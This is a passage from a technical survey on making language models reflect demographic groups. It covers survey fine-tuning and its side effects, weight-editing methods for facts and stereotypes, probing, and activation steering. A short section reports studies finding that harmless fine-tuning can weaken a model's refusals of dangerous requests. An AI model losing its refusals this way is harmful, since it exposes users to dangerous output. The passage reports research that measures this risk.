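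Each correlation in the study rests on only ten groups, so one unusual group can create a correlation or hide one. The near-perfect agreement between the two halves of the human sample doesn't remove this problem, because both halves contain the same ten groups. The correlations also describe groups, not individuals, so they can't show whether a simulated person holds a believable combination of opinions. OpinionGPT was trained on forum posts, so the study gives only indirect evidence about training on survey answers.

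### Effects on groups outside the training data

Training aimed at some groups can also affect others. In the *Population Fidelity* experiments, training aimed at Mexico lowered the overall score by an average of 0.010 within Mexico but by 0.035 within the other four countries. Training aimed at Germany had about the same small effect inside and outside Germany.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, targeted the groups that a model matched worst. They compared three open models, built in the United States, Poland and China, with World Values Survey answers for 63 personas defined by country, sex, age and education. No model favored its home country, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was furthest from people in China. They then trained a LoRA adapter for each model on its five worst-matched personas, using fewer than 1,200 examples and under 15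 minutes on a single GPU.

For the Polish model, Bielik-11B, training reduced the error by 16.8 percent, and all five targeted personas improved. The worst-matched personas were older Americans before training and older Chinese people afterward. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that training redistributed the bias instead of removing it.

A new list of worst-matched groups doesn't by itself prove that the training did harm. If five groups at the bottom improve enough, others take their place even if the model matches those others as well as before. To show harm, a researcher has to compare each untargeted group's error before and after training. The result does show that a developer who corrects only the worst cases will need to keep checking, and perhaps keep training, as other groups become the worst matched.

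### General knowledge and creative writing

Survey training can also affect abilities unrelated to groups. Jo looked for such effects in the one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on OpinionQA. Jo also fine-tuned the model separately on each of eight topics, such as religion, gender and the environment, and tested it on the others to see whether the gains carried over.

Training on one topic improved answers on another in all but one combination of topics. The gains were largest between related topics. For example, training on questions about COVID-19 or politics helped most with questions about trust in institutions. Some of this improvement, like some of the gain on OpinionQA as a whole, probably came from the model becoming less certain about everything.

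The training also lowered the same model's scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects including law, medicine and mathematics. In almost all of the 15 subjects Jo reports, the model answered fewer questions correctly and was less certain of its answers. Jo suspects that training the model to spread its probability over the answer letters of opinion questions disrupted how it uses answer letters in general. The training must also have changed which letter the model ranks first, because lower certainty alone would not make it answer fewer questions correctly. The model's open-ended replies did not noticeably change.

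Training on short written answers had nearly the opposite effects. Jo fine-tuned another copy of the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people name things such as something people read besides books. This copy did better on MMLU, but its short stories broke off early about one time in three and were more often about a girl in a village. Its jokes usually had a setup but no punchline, though the setups were more varied than those of the original model. It had learned from the game-show answers to stop after a few words. Jo used only eight open-ended prompts, so these examples show that such damage can occur but not how common it is.

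Results on larger models are mixed. Adilazuarda and colleagues also ran MMLU on their ten survey-trained adapters. Survey training lowered the average score from 35.1 to 33.6 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.4 to 42.8 for the instruction-trained version. The base model's adapters ranged from 19.7 for Turkish to 48.7 for Bengali, though all were trained on answers to the same kind of survey. Adding NormAd and Wikipedia to the survey answers raised the instruction-trained model's average to 52.6, above its original 45.4.

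These scores depend heavily on whether a model replies in the expected format. Gemma trained on NormAd alone scored 8.1, far below chance on four-option questions, and the researchers attribute such results to a weaker ability to follow instructions. The small declines after survey training may also reflect badly formatted replies rather than lost knowledge. Li, Sitaram and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on survey answers and found no decline on most tests of reasoning and school mathematics, and some scores improved. The studies suggest that survey training doesn't inevitably damage a larger model, but that developers need to test each trained version.

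### Safety behavior

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new examples are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) say this problem is known, but that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of it. Survey answers look harmless, so a team that trains on them might not think to check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

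The effect of fine-tuning on safety behavior varies in size and direction. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning in a language other than English tends to shift a model's safety behavior more than fine-tuning in English. In some models, mainly from the Qwen family, fine-tuning made compliance with harmful requests less likely, and fine-tuning in other languages often strengthened that effect. This matters for training on a community's own writing, much of which is not in English.

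Measuring these changes is also difficult. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety scores. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes reply to dangerous requests with incoherent text, which automated graders can't judge reliably. Whether a model appears less safe after fine-tuning could depend on the test and grader used.

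Research on teaching values to models is closer to survey training. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) found that training a model to hold certain values, even positive or neutral ones, can make it less safe or make it present itself as more human. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses ratings from value surveys as training data, and notes that little is known about whether the resulting changes extend beyond direct questions about values. Neither study trained models to reproduce the answers of particular demographic groups, so they can only suggest what such training might do to refusals.

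Survey training also risks teaching a chatbot some answers that developers would normally want it to avoid. CultureLLM's Arabic model, for example, is trained to agree strongly that men make better political leaders than women. Li and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 tended to consider several perspectives and call for respect, while their trained models usually stated a clear opinion. They regard this as an improvement, and for a simulated survey respondent it is. But a chatbot for the general public trained this way would present a majority's opinion as its own advice, including to members of that culture who disagree.

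## Editing weights to change how groups are described

Weight editing changes only a few chosen parts of a model to try to avoid the side effects of broader training. Researchers developed it to correct outdated facts and later applied it to stereotypes.

### Changing one fact

Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward component, which processes each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these components recall facts in GPT-2 XL. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. They then added random noise to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one saved activation each time to see which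 ones brought the answer back.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward components of the middle layers.

The researchers therefore treat a middle feed-forward component as a store of keys and values. Its first half turns the subject into a vector (a list of numbers), the key k. Its second half, a matrix of weights W, multiplies k to produce another vector, the value, which carries information about the subject.

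Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. It first finds the key, k\*, by running the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the resulting vectors. It then searches for a new value, v\*, that would make the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else. Finally, it changes the weights to

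W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Here v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the current one, and C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. This update disturbs the values of the other keys less than any other change that makes the matrix return v\* for k\*.

The edit still changes the values of some other keys. If C were the identity matrix, a key at right angles to k\* would keep its old value, while a key of the same length as k\* and at 60 degrees to it would receive half of the change. An edit to "nurse" can therefore also affect "midwife" if the model gives the two words similar keys, whether or not the researcher wants that.

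### Editing many facts, and learning to edit

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts. Their version, MEMIT, changes a matrix by

RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where K₁ contains the new keys, R contains the gap for each new value, and C₀ is a summary of the existing keys, scaled to set how strongly the method protects them. ROME forces an exact match for one key, while MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new associations.

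MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it calculates target activations for layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on through layer 8, so that the six layers contribute about equally. The table gives results, in percentages, after 10,000 edits that inserted correct facts.

| | Gives the new answer | Gives it when rephrased | Correct on unrelated facts |
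|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin et al., 2021) introduces MEND, which trains a second network to make the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight. For one token and one weight matrix, the gradient is the product of two vectors, the matrix's input u and the error signal δ at its output. MEND's editor network alters these vectors to produce ũ and δ̃. The weights W then become W − αδ̃ũᵀ, where α is a learned step size. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the editor network processes 20,000 numbers instead of the 100 million in the full gradient.

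The editor network learns from practice edits by minimizing two losses. The first is high if the edited model gives a low probability to the right answer to a rephrased question. The second is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' answers to an unrelated question. Once trained, the network can produce a new edit in a single step.

### From facts to stereotypes

StereoSet, a common test of bias, contains sentences such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". Each has a stereotyped completion ("soft"), an anti-stereotyped one ("determined") and a meaningless one ("fish"). A model's stereotype score is the percentage of cases where it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to the anti-stereotyped one, and the ideal score is 50%.

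A stereotype is harder to edit than the location of a building because there is no correct answer to insert. In *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat the anti-stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. For the sentence about girls, ROME would find the key for "girls" and search for a value that makes "tend to be more determined than boys" more likely. The edit succeeds if that sentence becomes more probable than the one with "soft". These target phrases average about ten tokens, compared with one or two for most factual edits, and much of each phrase is unrelated to the stereotype.

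Yan and colleagues tested seven methods on Llama 2 7B, using 929 pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype. Two of the methods change no weights. SERAC stores edits in a memory and passes relevant prompts to a separate model, and IKE puts examples in the prompt. The table shows percentages after a single edit.

| Method | Pair reversed | Unrelated predictions unchanged | All paraphrases reversed |
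|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 40.0 | 97.3 | 1.7 |
| The same, with small changes only | 3.8 | 98.6 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 91.7 | 96.7 | 6.2 |
| ROME | 95.8 | 97.4 | 5.0 |
| MEMIT | 94.2 | 98.8 | 3.1 |
| SERAC | 99.3 | 99.6 | 2.8 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 74.3 | 0.0 |

Most of the methods reversed the edited pair but not its paraphrases. To pass the paraphrase test, each of three anti-stereotyped paraphrases must be more probable than each of three stereotyped ones, which would happen only 5 percent of the time if the six were in random order. The low scores therefore show that the edits gave the new wordings no clear advantage, but they don't prove that the model still prefers the stereotype. Success also depended on the model. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, ROME reversed 82 percent of pairs, MEMIT 40 percent and MEND none.

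### Many edits in a row

A developer would want to correct hundreds of stereotypes, but repeated editing worked much less well than single edits. After hundreds of edits, only about 40 percent of the edited pairs stayed reversed with most methods, compared with close to 100 percent with SERAC. With ROME, MEMIT and MEND, answers to unrelated prompts changed markedly after more than 32 edits.

The next table gives Llama 2's scores before and after repeated editing. CrowS-Pairs is another set of stereotype pairs with an ideal score of 50. WinoGrande tests reasoning with two options per question, so guessing scores 50. OpenBookQA tests science knowledge.

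| | CrowS-Pairs | WinoGrande | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 66.9 | 69.1 | 31.4 |
| ROME | 47.5 | 50.1 | 14.5 |
| MEMIT | 42.1 | 50.8 | 14.9 |
| MEND | 52.7 | 50.7 | 15.2 |
| Fine-tuning with small changes only | 64.8 | 68.6 | 31.3 |

MEMIT's score of 42.1 is further from 50 than ROME's or MEND's, and it means the edited model prefers the anti-stereotyped sentence more often than not. Yan and colleagues still count it as the best result for bias because it is the lowest score.

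A bigger problem is that much of the apparent reduction in bias could come from lost ability. A model too damaged to tell sensible sentences from senseless ones would score about 50 on both CrowS-Pairs and WinoGrande, and three of the edited models scored close to that. The only method in the table that preserved ability hardly changed the bias score.

One remedy the researchers tried was to edit only the informative words, starting where the two sentences diverge. In the example, the edit would focus on "determined" and ignore the shared opening. With fine-tuning, this raised the share of pairs that stayed reversed after all 929 edits from 40 to 71 percent, but only 9 percent of unrelated predictions remained unchanged.

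### Removing a direction with DAMA

Instead of correcting sentences one at a time, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, tried to remove a whole pattern. Their method, DAMA, targets the link between professions and gendered pronouns. They gave LLaMA models prompts about people in different professions and measured the probability of "he" minus that of "she". Annotators in an earlier study had rated each profession from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for the gender in its definition, x_f, and once for its stereotype, x_s. Limisiewicz and colleagues then fitted the equation

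P(he) − P(she) = a_s·x_s + a_f·x_f + b.

"Lifeguard" is neutral by definition but has a stereotype rating of 0.6. For the model with 7 billion parameters, a_s is 0.235 and b is 0.072, so the equation puts "he" about 21 percentage points ahead of "she" (0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072 = 0.213).

DAMA takes the keys that these prompts produce in a layer and computes the values that would lead the model to write "he", "she" or "they". A statistical method, partial least squares, then finds the directions in the layer's output that best connect the keys to the gendered values. If B contains those directions as columns, DAMA multiplies the layer's weights by

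I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ.

Removing a direction sets the output to zero along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. In two dimensions, removing the horizontal direction would turn the vector (3, 4) into (0, 4). In the 7-billion-parameter model, DAMA removed 256 directions from each of nine upper layers.

After the edit, the equation puts "he" about 1 point behind "she" for a lifeguard. But DAMA also removed most of the gender information that comes from a word's definition. For a word that is female by definition, such as "businesswoman", and carries no further stereotype, the lead the equation gives "she" falls from 25 points to 4. The larger models show a similar pattern.

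| LLaMA model | Effect of stereotype (a_s), before and after | Effect of definition (a_f), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.235, −0.005 | 0.320, 0.038 |
| 13 billion | 0.270, 0.148 | 0.351, 0.222 |
| 30 billion | 0.265, 0.105 | 0.343, 0.172 |
| 65 billion | 0.249, 0.185 | 0.316, 0.251 |

The benefit was also narrow. Weakening the link between "lifeguard" and "he" evidently does little to weaken the link between "girls" and "soft". The smallest model's stereotype score fell only from 71.9 to 69.3 on StereoSet's gender sentences, which include the one about girls.

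The researchers also tested MEMIT, which lowered a_s only from 0.235 to 0.209. They suggest that its edits change particular associations and don't carry over to professions outside the training set. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter lowered the StereoSet score further, to 62.9, but nearly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 26.1 to 51.1. DAMA raised perplexity only to 28.9.

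### BiasEdit

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, adapted MEND so that a trained editor network makes stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally likely. For the sentence about girls, the first of its two losses is

KL(P_soft ‖ P_determined) + KL(P_determined ‖ P_soft),

which is zero only when the edited model treats the two versions alike. The second loss is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the "fish" version before and after the edit, and it discourages damage to the model's general command of language. Training minimizes the first loss plus a multiple of the second.

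The researchers measured damage with a language-modeling score, the percentage of comparisons in which a model gives a higher probability to a meaningful sentence than to a meaningless one. Without the second loss, GPT-2's score fell by 52 to 62 points. The table shows results with both losses.

| Model | Stereotype score for gender, before and after | Race | Religion | Fall in language-modeling score |
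|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6, 49.4 | 61.6, 56.3 | 62.6, 53.6 | 1.9 to 8.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3, 48.6 | 64.2, 55.9 | 62.4, 47.4 | 4.4 to 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2, 46.2 | 65.0, 51.5 | 56.1, 50.4 | 0.0 to 8.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3, 49.2 | 65.0, 53.5 | 60.9, 51.1 | 10.0 to 13.4 |

Stereotype scores moved much closer to 50 in nearly every case, and one editor network handled all three kinds of bias. Xu and colleagues also describe "little to no impact" on general abilities, which is fair for most of their question-answering tests, but Llama 3 lost 10 to 13 points on the language-modeling score and about 5 on a reading test. One possible reason is that an edit can equalize "soft" and "determined" by lowering the probability of the likelier word, which brings it closer to that of "fish".

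The editor network computed each edit from a batch of test sentences, and the researchers averaged the results over many such edits, so the stereotype scores don't show how a single edited model would treat sentences not used in the edit. A model could also score 50 without assigning equal probabilities to the sentences in each pair, if it strongly preferred the stereotype in half of the pairs and had equally strong reverse preferences in the other half.

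The test is also sensitive to word choice. Replacing the completions with synonyms lowered Llama 3's gender score from 72.3 to 45.4, which removed most of the measured bias without any editing of the model. On the same synonym test, BiasEdit moved Mistral's gender score from 48.2 to 58.2, further from 50.

These studies also don't settle where to edit. Xu and colleagues restored activations one at a time, as in the ROME study, and found that the lower layers of GPT-2 contributed most to bias. But editing those layers did much more damage, so the researchers edited the upper ones instead. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) still describes the location of stereotypes in a model as largely unknown. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which also tests BiasEdit, warns that reducing the targeted bias can make others worse.

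### Editing compared with preference training

DPO can also teach a model to prefer one sentence in a pair, so developers need to know when to edit instead. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with editing for reducing toxic language. Its editing method, ProFS, is a projection like DAMA. It takes pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and removes a component that reflects common words such as "the". It then finds the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences and projects them out of the weights.

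The ProFS paper shows that, in a simplified model, DPO's first training step averages similar differences over all the pairs. Each difference mixes the toxic direction with noise, and DPO needs many pairs for the noise to cancel out. ProFS estimates the shared direction directly, so the paper calls it a denoised version of one DPO step. With 500 pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2's toxicity from 48.0 to 26.8 percent, while DPO reached 36.4 percent with 2,000 pairs. ProFS raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO left it almost unchanged.

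ProFS also worked just as well when half of the labels were wrong. Suppose that two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), so DPO would move the model along the first coordinate. If someone mislabels the second pair, its difference becomes (−3, 1) and the average becomes (0, 1), so DPO would move the model along the second coordinate instead. ProFS removes the first coordinate in both cases because it depends on squares and products of the coordinates, which stay the same when both coordinates of a difference change sign.

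This robustness is a serious limitation for representing groups, because ProFS learns which direction separates the answers but not which answer people prefer. If a majority prefers answer 1 and a minority prefers answer 2, both groups' preferences produce essentially the same edit. This doesn't matter for toxicity, because removing the toxic direction makes the model write harmless text. Removing the direction for a political opinion would only make the model less able to express either side.

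BiasEdit's first loss also ignores the direction of a preference, because exchanging "soft" and "determined" leaves it unchanged. With ROME and MEMIT, the researcher sets the direction by choosing the new answer, so the argument about DPO doesn't apply to them. A projection is therefore a reasonable choice for removing something that nobody wants, especially when labels are few or unreliable. To match preferences that differ between groups, a developer needs DPO or another method that uses the direction of each preference.

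### Equal probabilities and a group's own answers

Most of these edits aim for neutrality, which helps a model describe groups without stereotypes but does not help with subgroup fidelity. If 70 percent of a group agrees with a statement, an edit that makes the model equally likely to agree or disagree leaves it off by 20 points. The edited model also gives the same answer for every group, which erases real differences of opinion along with the stereotypes.

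Even the evidence on description is indirect. The bias tests for DAMA and BiasEdit, like those of Yan and colleagues, measure the probabilities a model assigns to prepared words and sentences. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for bias in text the model writes itself. The studies don't show that an edited model would write a less stereotyped story about a girl, or that girls would find the story more accurate.

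No published study appears to edit weights to bring a model's answers closer to those of a particular group. One could in principle adapt BiasEdit by replacing its first loss with the one Suh and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the forward KL divergence from the group's survey answers. ROME and MEMIT are less suitable because they store each fact as a subject, a relation and one object, and MEMIT explicitly rules out two different objects for the same subject and relation. MEMIT could store the claim that Mormons favor a policy, but not that 60 percent favor it and 40 percent oppose it.

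The test sets also cover few groups. DAMA's bias tests cover only gender. Of the 929 pairs that Yan and colleagues edited, 393 concern race, 113 gender, 44 religion and 379 professions. BiasEdit's StereoSet test has 962 sentences on race, 253 on gender and only 77 on religion, so a religion score near 50 has a standard error of about 6 points. None of these studies reports separate results for non-binary people, small religions or combinations of traits, so they provide no evidence about most under-examined groups.

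Adding knowledge about a group is closer to what weight editing was built for. A developer could use MEMIT to insert the holidays and leaders of a small religion, for example, but there appears to be no published test of editing on facts about under-examined groups. The closest work, *CrossCult-KIBench* (2026), tests whether editing can make a model that processes images interpret an image differently for different cultures. It argues that standard editing mainly replaces existing facts and can't supply culturally specific responses that the model lacks.

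*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between concepts that are missing from a model and concepts that are stored in it but that it fails to recognize in a picture. Only the missing concepts require adding new knowledge. The benchmark takes its cultural knowledge from English Wikipedia, which has its own Western bias.

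## Finding and steering demographic information inside a model

Which intervention can improve a model's answers for a group depends partly on how much information about the group the model already contains. If it contains little, someone has to supply more through survey answers, community writing or inserted facts. If it has the information but doesn't use it, a change that takes less work, such as activation steering, might be enough.

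### Information that doesn't reach the answers

GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, using two-option questions about names, cities and customs. They compared seven models' answers to questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali with their answers to questions in English that followed a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Naming the country usually raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and by as much as 68 for one small model in Bengali. The models had much of the information, but often didn't use it when the language of the question was the only clue to the country.

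Opinions are harder to judge because they have no correct answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) had three open models answer World Values Survey questions for 66 countries and regions. The percentages the models stated were closer to the real answers (similarity of 0.84 to 0.88) than their next-token probabilities were (0.77 to 0.80). The two methods gave different top answers on 37 percent of questions.

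However, a model's stated percentages don't necessarily reflect more knowledge than its probabilities do. The top answers from both methods were about equally close to people's, so the stated percentages did better because they spread the answers more widely. With no country named in the prompt, one model's stated percentages matched Mongolia better than they matched 64 of the other places, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. This happened because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly.

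Instead of relying on a language model's answers, researchers can train a probe, a small model that makes predictions from the language model's activations. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang found that probes matched the answers of 22 demographic groups 52 to 66 percent better than the models' outputs did. Probing was competitive with fine-tuning and took almost 300 times less computation. The researchers attribute the outputs' worse match to the model's last step, which converts activations into token probabilities. But when Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) tested probing on six national elections with seven models in *Reading Between the Tokens*, it predicted preferences better than the outputs only some of the time.

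### A map of groups inside Mistral-7B

A probe learns from people's real answers, so its success may partly reflect its training data. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, first tested, without a probe, whether groups with similar opinions also have similar activations.

Robbani, an independent researcher, took Pew survey answers from 169 groups, each defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The distance between two groups' opinions was the average Wasserstein distance between their answers on up to 300 questions. Robbani then gave Mistral-7B short descriptions of each group, in four wordings, and recorded its activations at 1,089 locations. These were 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention components), 32 feed-forward outputs, and 33 readings of the residual stream (the running total to which every component adds its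 output).

The distance between two groups at a location depends on the angle between their activation vectors. The score for that location is the rank correlation between these distances and the distances in opinion, much like the structure score in *Population Fidelity*.

With 1,024 heads to choose from, the best one could reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 by luck. To correct for this, Robbani chose the best head using some of the wordings or groups and scored it on the others. The corrected correlations reached 0.63. Heads beat the residual stream for five of the six combinations of traits, possibly because adding all the components together dilutes the signal.

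The 16th head in layer 11 had a significant correlation for all six combinations, from 0.33 to 0.67. Robbani singled it out because it kept appearing among the best heads, so this was not a fully independent test. Another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had a similar head in a different location, and the overall pattern held in that model for every combination except race and religion.

The results for race were weak in both models. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head in Mistral scored 0.45 with one wording and 0.16 with another. After Robbani adjusted for similarity in the wording of the group labels, the correlation for head 16 was 0.23 and no longer significant. The same adjustment cut the correlation for education and income from 0.67 to 0.35, so part of that strong result came from the wording of the labels, which follow a natural order.

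A good map of groups was of little use for predicting their answers. Robbani trained a probe on head 16 and tested it on groups left out of the training. Its predictions were 21 to 31 percent closer to the real answers than the model's own. But a baseline that ignored identity and gave each group the average answers of the others did much better. For groups defined by age and party, the average error was 0.300 for the model, 0.211 for the probe and 0.133 for the baseline.

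The probe also failed to rank the groups on individual questions. Its correlation with the true ranking was between −0.05 and 0.07, although a correlation of at least 0.81 was possible even with sampling noise. The probe had mostly learned how people in general answer each question. Some of the 52 to 66 percent improvement that Jahanparast and colleagues found could also come from learning this general pattern, because they scored each group separately.

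### Whether the model uses the map

Robbani tested how much identity affects Mistral's answers by replacing the whole identity in the prompt. Naming the right group instead of another brought the prediction closer to that group's real answers by about 0.004, less than 2 percent of the total error of 0.37. On a different set of questions, the swap moved predictions by 3.2 percent of their error, and by 3.9 percent in a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions.

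These percentages understate how responsive the model is. The baseline's success shows that much of the error concerns the question rather than the group, and real groups often differ only slightly. Comparing the change in the model's answer with the real difference between the groups is more informative. In the one example Robbani gives, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differ by 11 points, but swapping the identity moves the model's answer by only 1.7 points, about 15 percent of the real gap.

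Robbani then used patching, the technique that the ROME study used to locate facts. Robbani ran the model on a prompt about one group and, at the word naming the identity, replaced the activations of all 32 heads in a layer with those from a prompt about another group. If the model used that information, its answer should have moved toward the second group's real answers. For each combination of traits, Robbani tested 12 pairs of groups, using the 20 questions on which each pair disagreed most. The table gives the results for layer 11. Because the full analysis includes 12 tests, a p-value must be below about 0.004 to count as significant.

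| Traits that define the groups | Best head's correlation, corrected | Change from swapping the identity, as a share of error | p-value for patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59 to 0.63 | 2.6% | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 to 0.63 | 1.0% | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.41 to 0.52 | 3.6% | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 to 0.41 | 9.2% | 0.002 |
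| Race and religion | 0.21 to 0.32 | 1.2% | 0.27 |

Patching had a clear effect only for race and ideology, where it achieved 42 percent of the effect of swapping the whole identity, even though their map was one of the weakest. Education and income had one of the best maps, but patching them had no detectable effect in any layer. Robbani concludes that the faithfulness of an internal map doesn't determine whether the model uses it.

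The evidence for this conclusion is thin. With only 12 pairs per combination, the test could easily miss a real effect. It also changed one layer at a time, so it could miss information repeated across several layers. Six combinations are too few to show whether better maps correlate with stronger effects. Robbani also ran the patching only on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023.

A simpler explanation for some of the results is that the model may lose most of a good map before it answers, rather than fail to use it. Robbani measured the maps with prompts that described a group but asked no question. When the prompt included a question, the correlation at head 16 fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income, and from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party. Map quality measured with questions included still showed no link to the effect of patching, but this comparison also had only six data points.

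The model seems to lack a reliable internal representation of race and religion, so new survey data looks more promising than steering for these categories. The study can't show which approach would suit non-binary people, because none of its six combinations includes gender.

### Steering toward a culture

For steering toward a culture, the contrasting prompts can differ only in whether they include a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The direction at a chosen layer is then

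v = average activation with the sentence − average activation without it.

Subtracting one average from the other largely cancels out whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topics of the questions. Steering replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where v is the difference between the averages and α sets the strength. If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0), and an α of 0.5 would add 1 to the first coordinate of h. A negative α steers in the opposite direction.

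Directions take little computation and storage. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) reports that a direction for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up less than 10 kilobytes, compared with about 50 megabytes for a LoRA adapter. A developer could therefore keep a separate direction for each of hundreds of groups. Steering improved scores on tests of social bias but did not consistently help with knowledge or reasoning, which fits the idea that it can bring out information already in the model but not add more.

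Veselovsky and colleagues tried to close the gap they had found by steering Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how often the model chose the answer that fit the local culture.

| Questions | Local language only | Steered | Country named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Questions written by an OpenAI model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test | 75% | 77% | 86% |

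Steering helped on all four sets but never as much as naming the country. It helped least on CulturalBench, the only set the researchers did not generate themselves. A direction computed only from questions about names worked about as well on the other sets, except cities, where it reached 67 percent. The model therefore seems to have a fairly general representation of a local setting.

In open-ended writing, steering did better than naming the country. Naming the country made a model's stories more alike and more stereotyped, while steered stories were nearly as varied as those written with no country named. Another language model judged the steered stories less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than those written with the country named. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody from these cultures read the stories.

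They also averaged the directions for the other cultures and applied the result to a culture left out of the average. This also improved the model's answers for that culture, so the direction may represent "not American" rather than, say, "Turkish". Every question had one American option, so the model could have improved just by avoiding it. The improvement persisted when each option came from a different culture, but the researchers left a rigorous test for later work.

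### Steering toward a political view

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found political directions without contrasting prompts. They had three 7-billion-parameter models begin statements in the voice of each of 552 US politicians, and trained a probe on each attention head to predict the politician's liberal-to-conservative position, as measured by voting records. The best probes' predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the measured positions. Without further training, the probes also ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they did not rely only on memorized scores for politicians.

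The researchers then added the probes' directions to the most predictive heads while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated each essay's slant, after its ratings of a sample closely matched those of ten people. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and worst on free speech and trust in science.

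This is good evidence that steering can change how conservative a text sounds. It doesn't show that the text matches what conservative voters think, because the study didn't compare the essays with survey answers and based its steering directions on politicians. A single axis also can't describe a group whose members hold a mix of views, such as conservative ones on marriage and liberal ones on welfare.

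Two studies steer models toward demographic groups more directly. Jahanparast and colleagues found attention-head features that respond to particular groups, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features. Changing those features moved the model's answers closer to or further from a group's answers.

In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a model's activations for different simulated people spread out in the middle layers and bunch together in the upper ones. For each value of a trait, such as being married, they take the average activation for that value and subtract the average for all values of the trait. They then add the result to the model's activations, with some random noise so that simulated people with the same traits differ. On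 the World Values Survey, this made the answers of four open models more varied and closer to people's answers.

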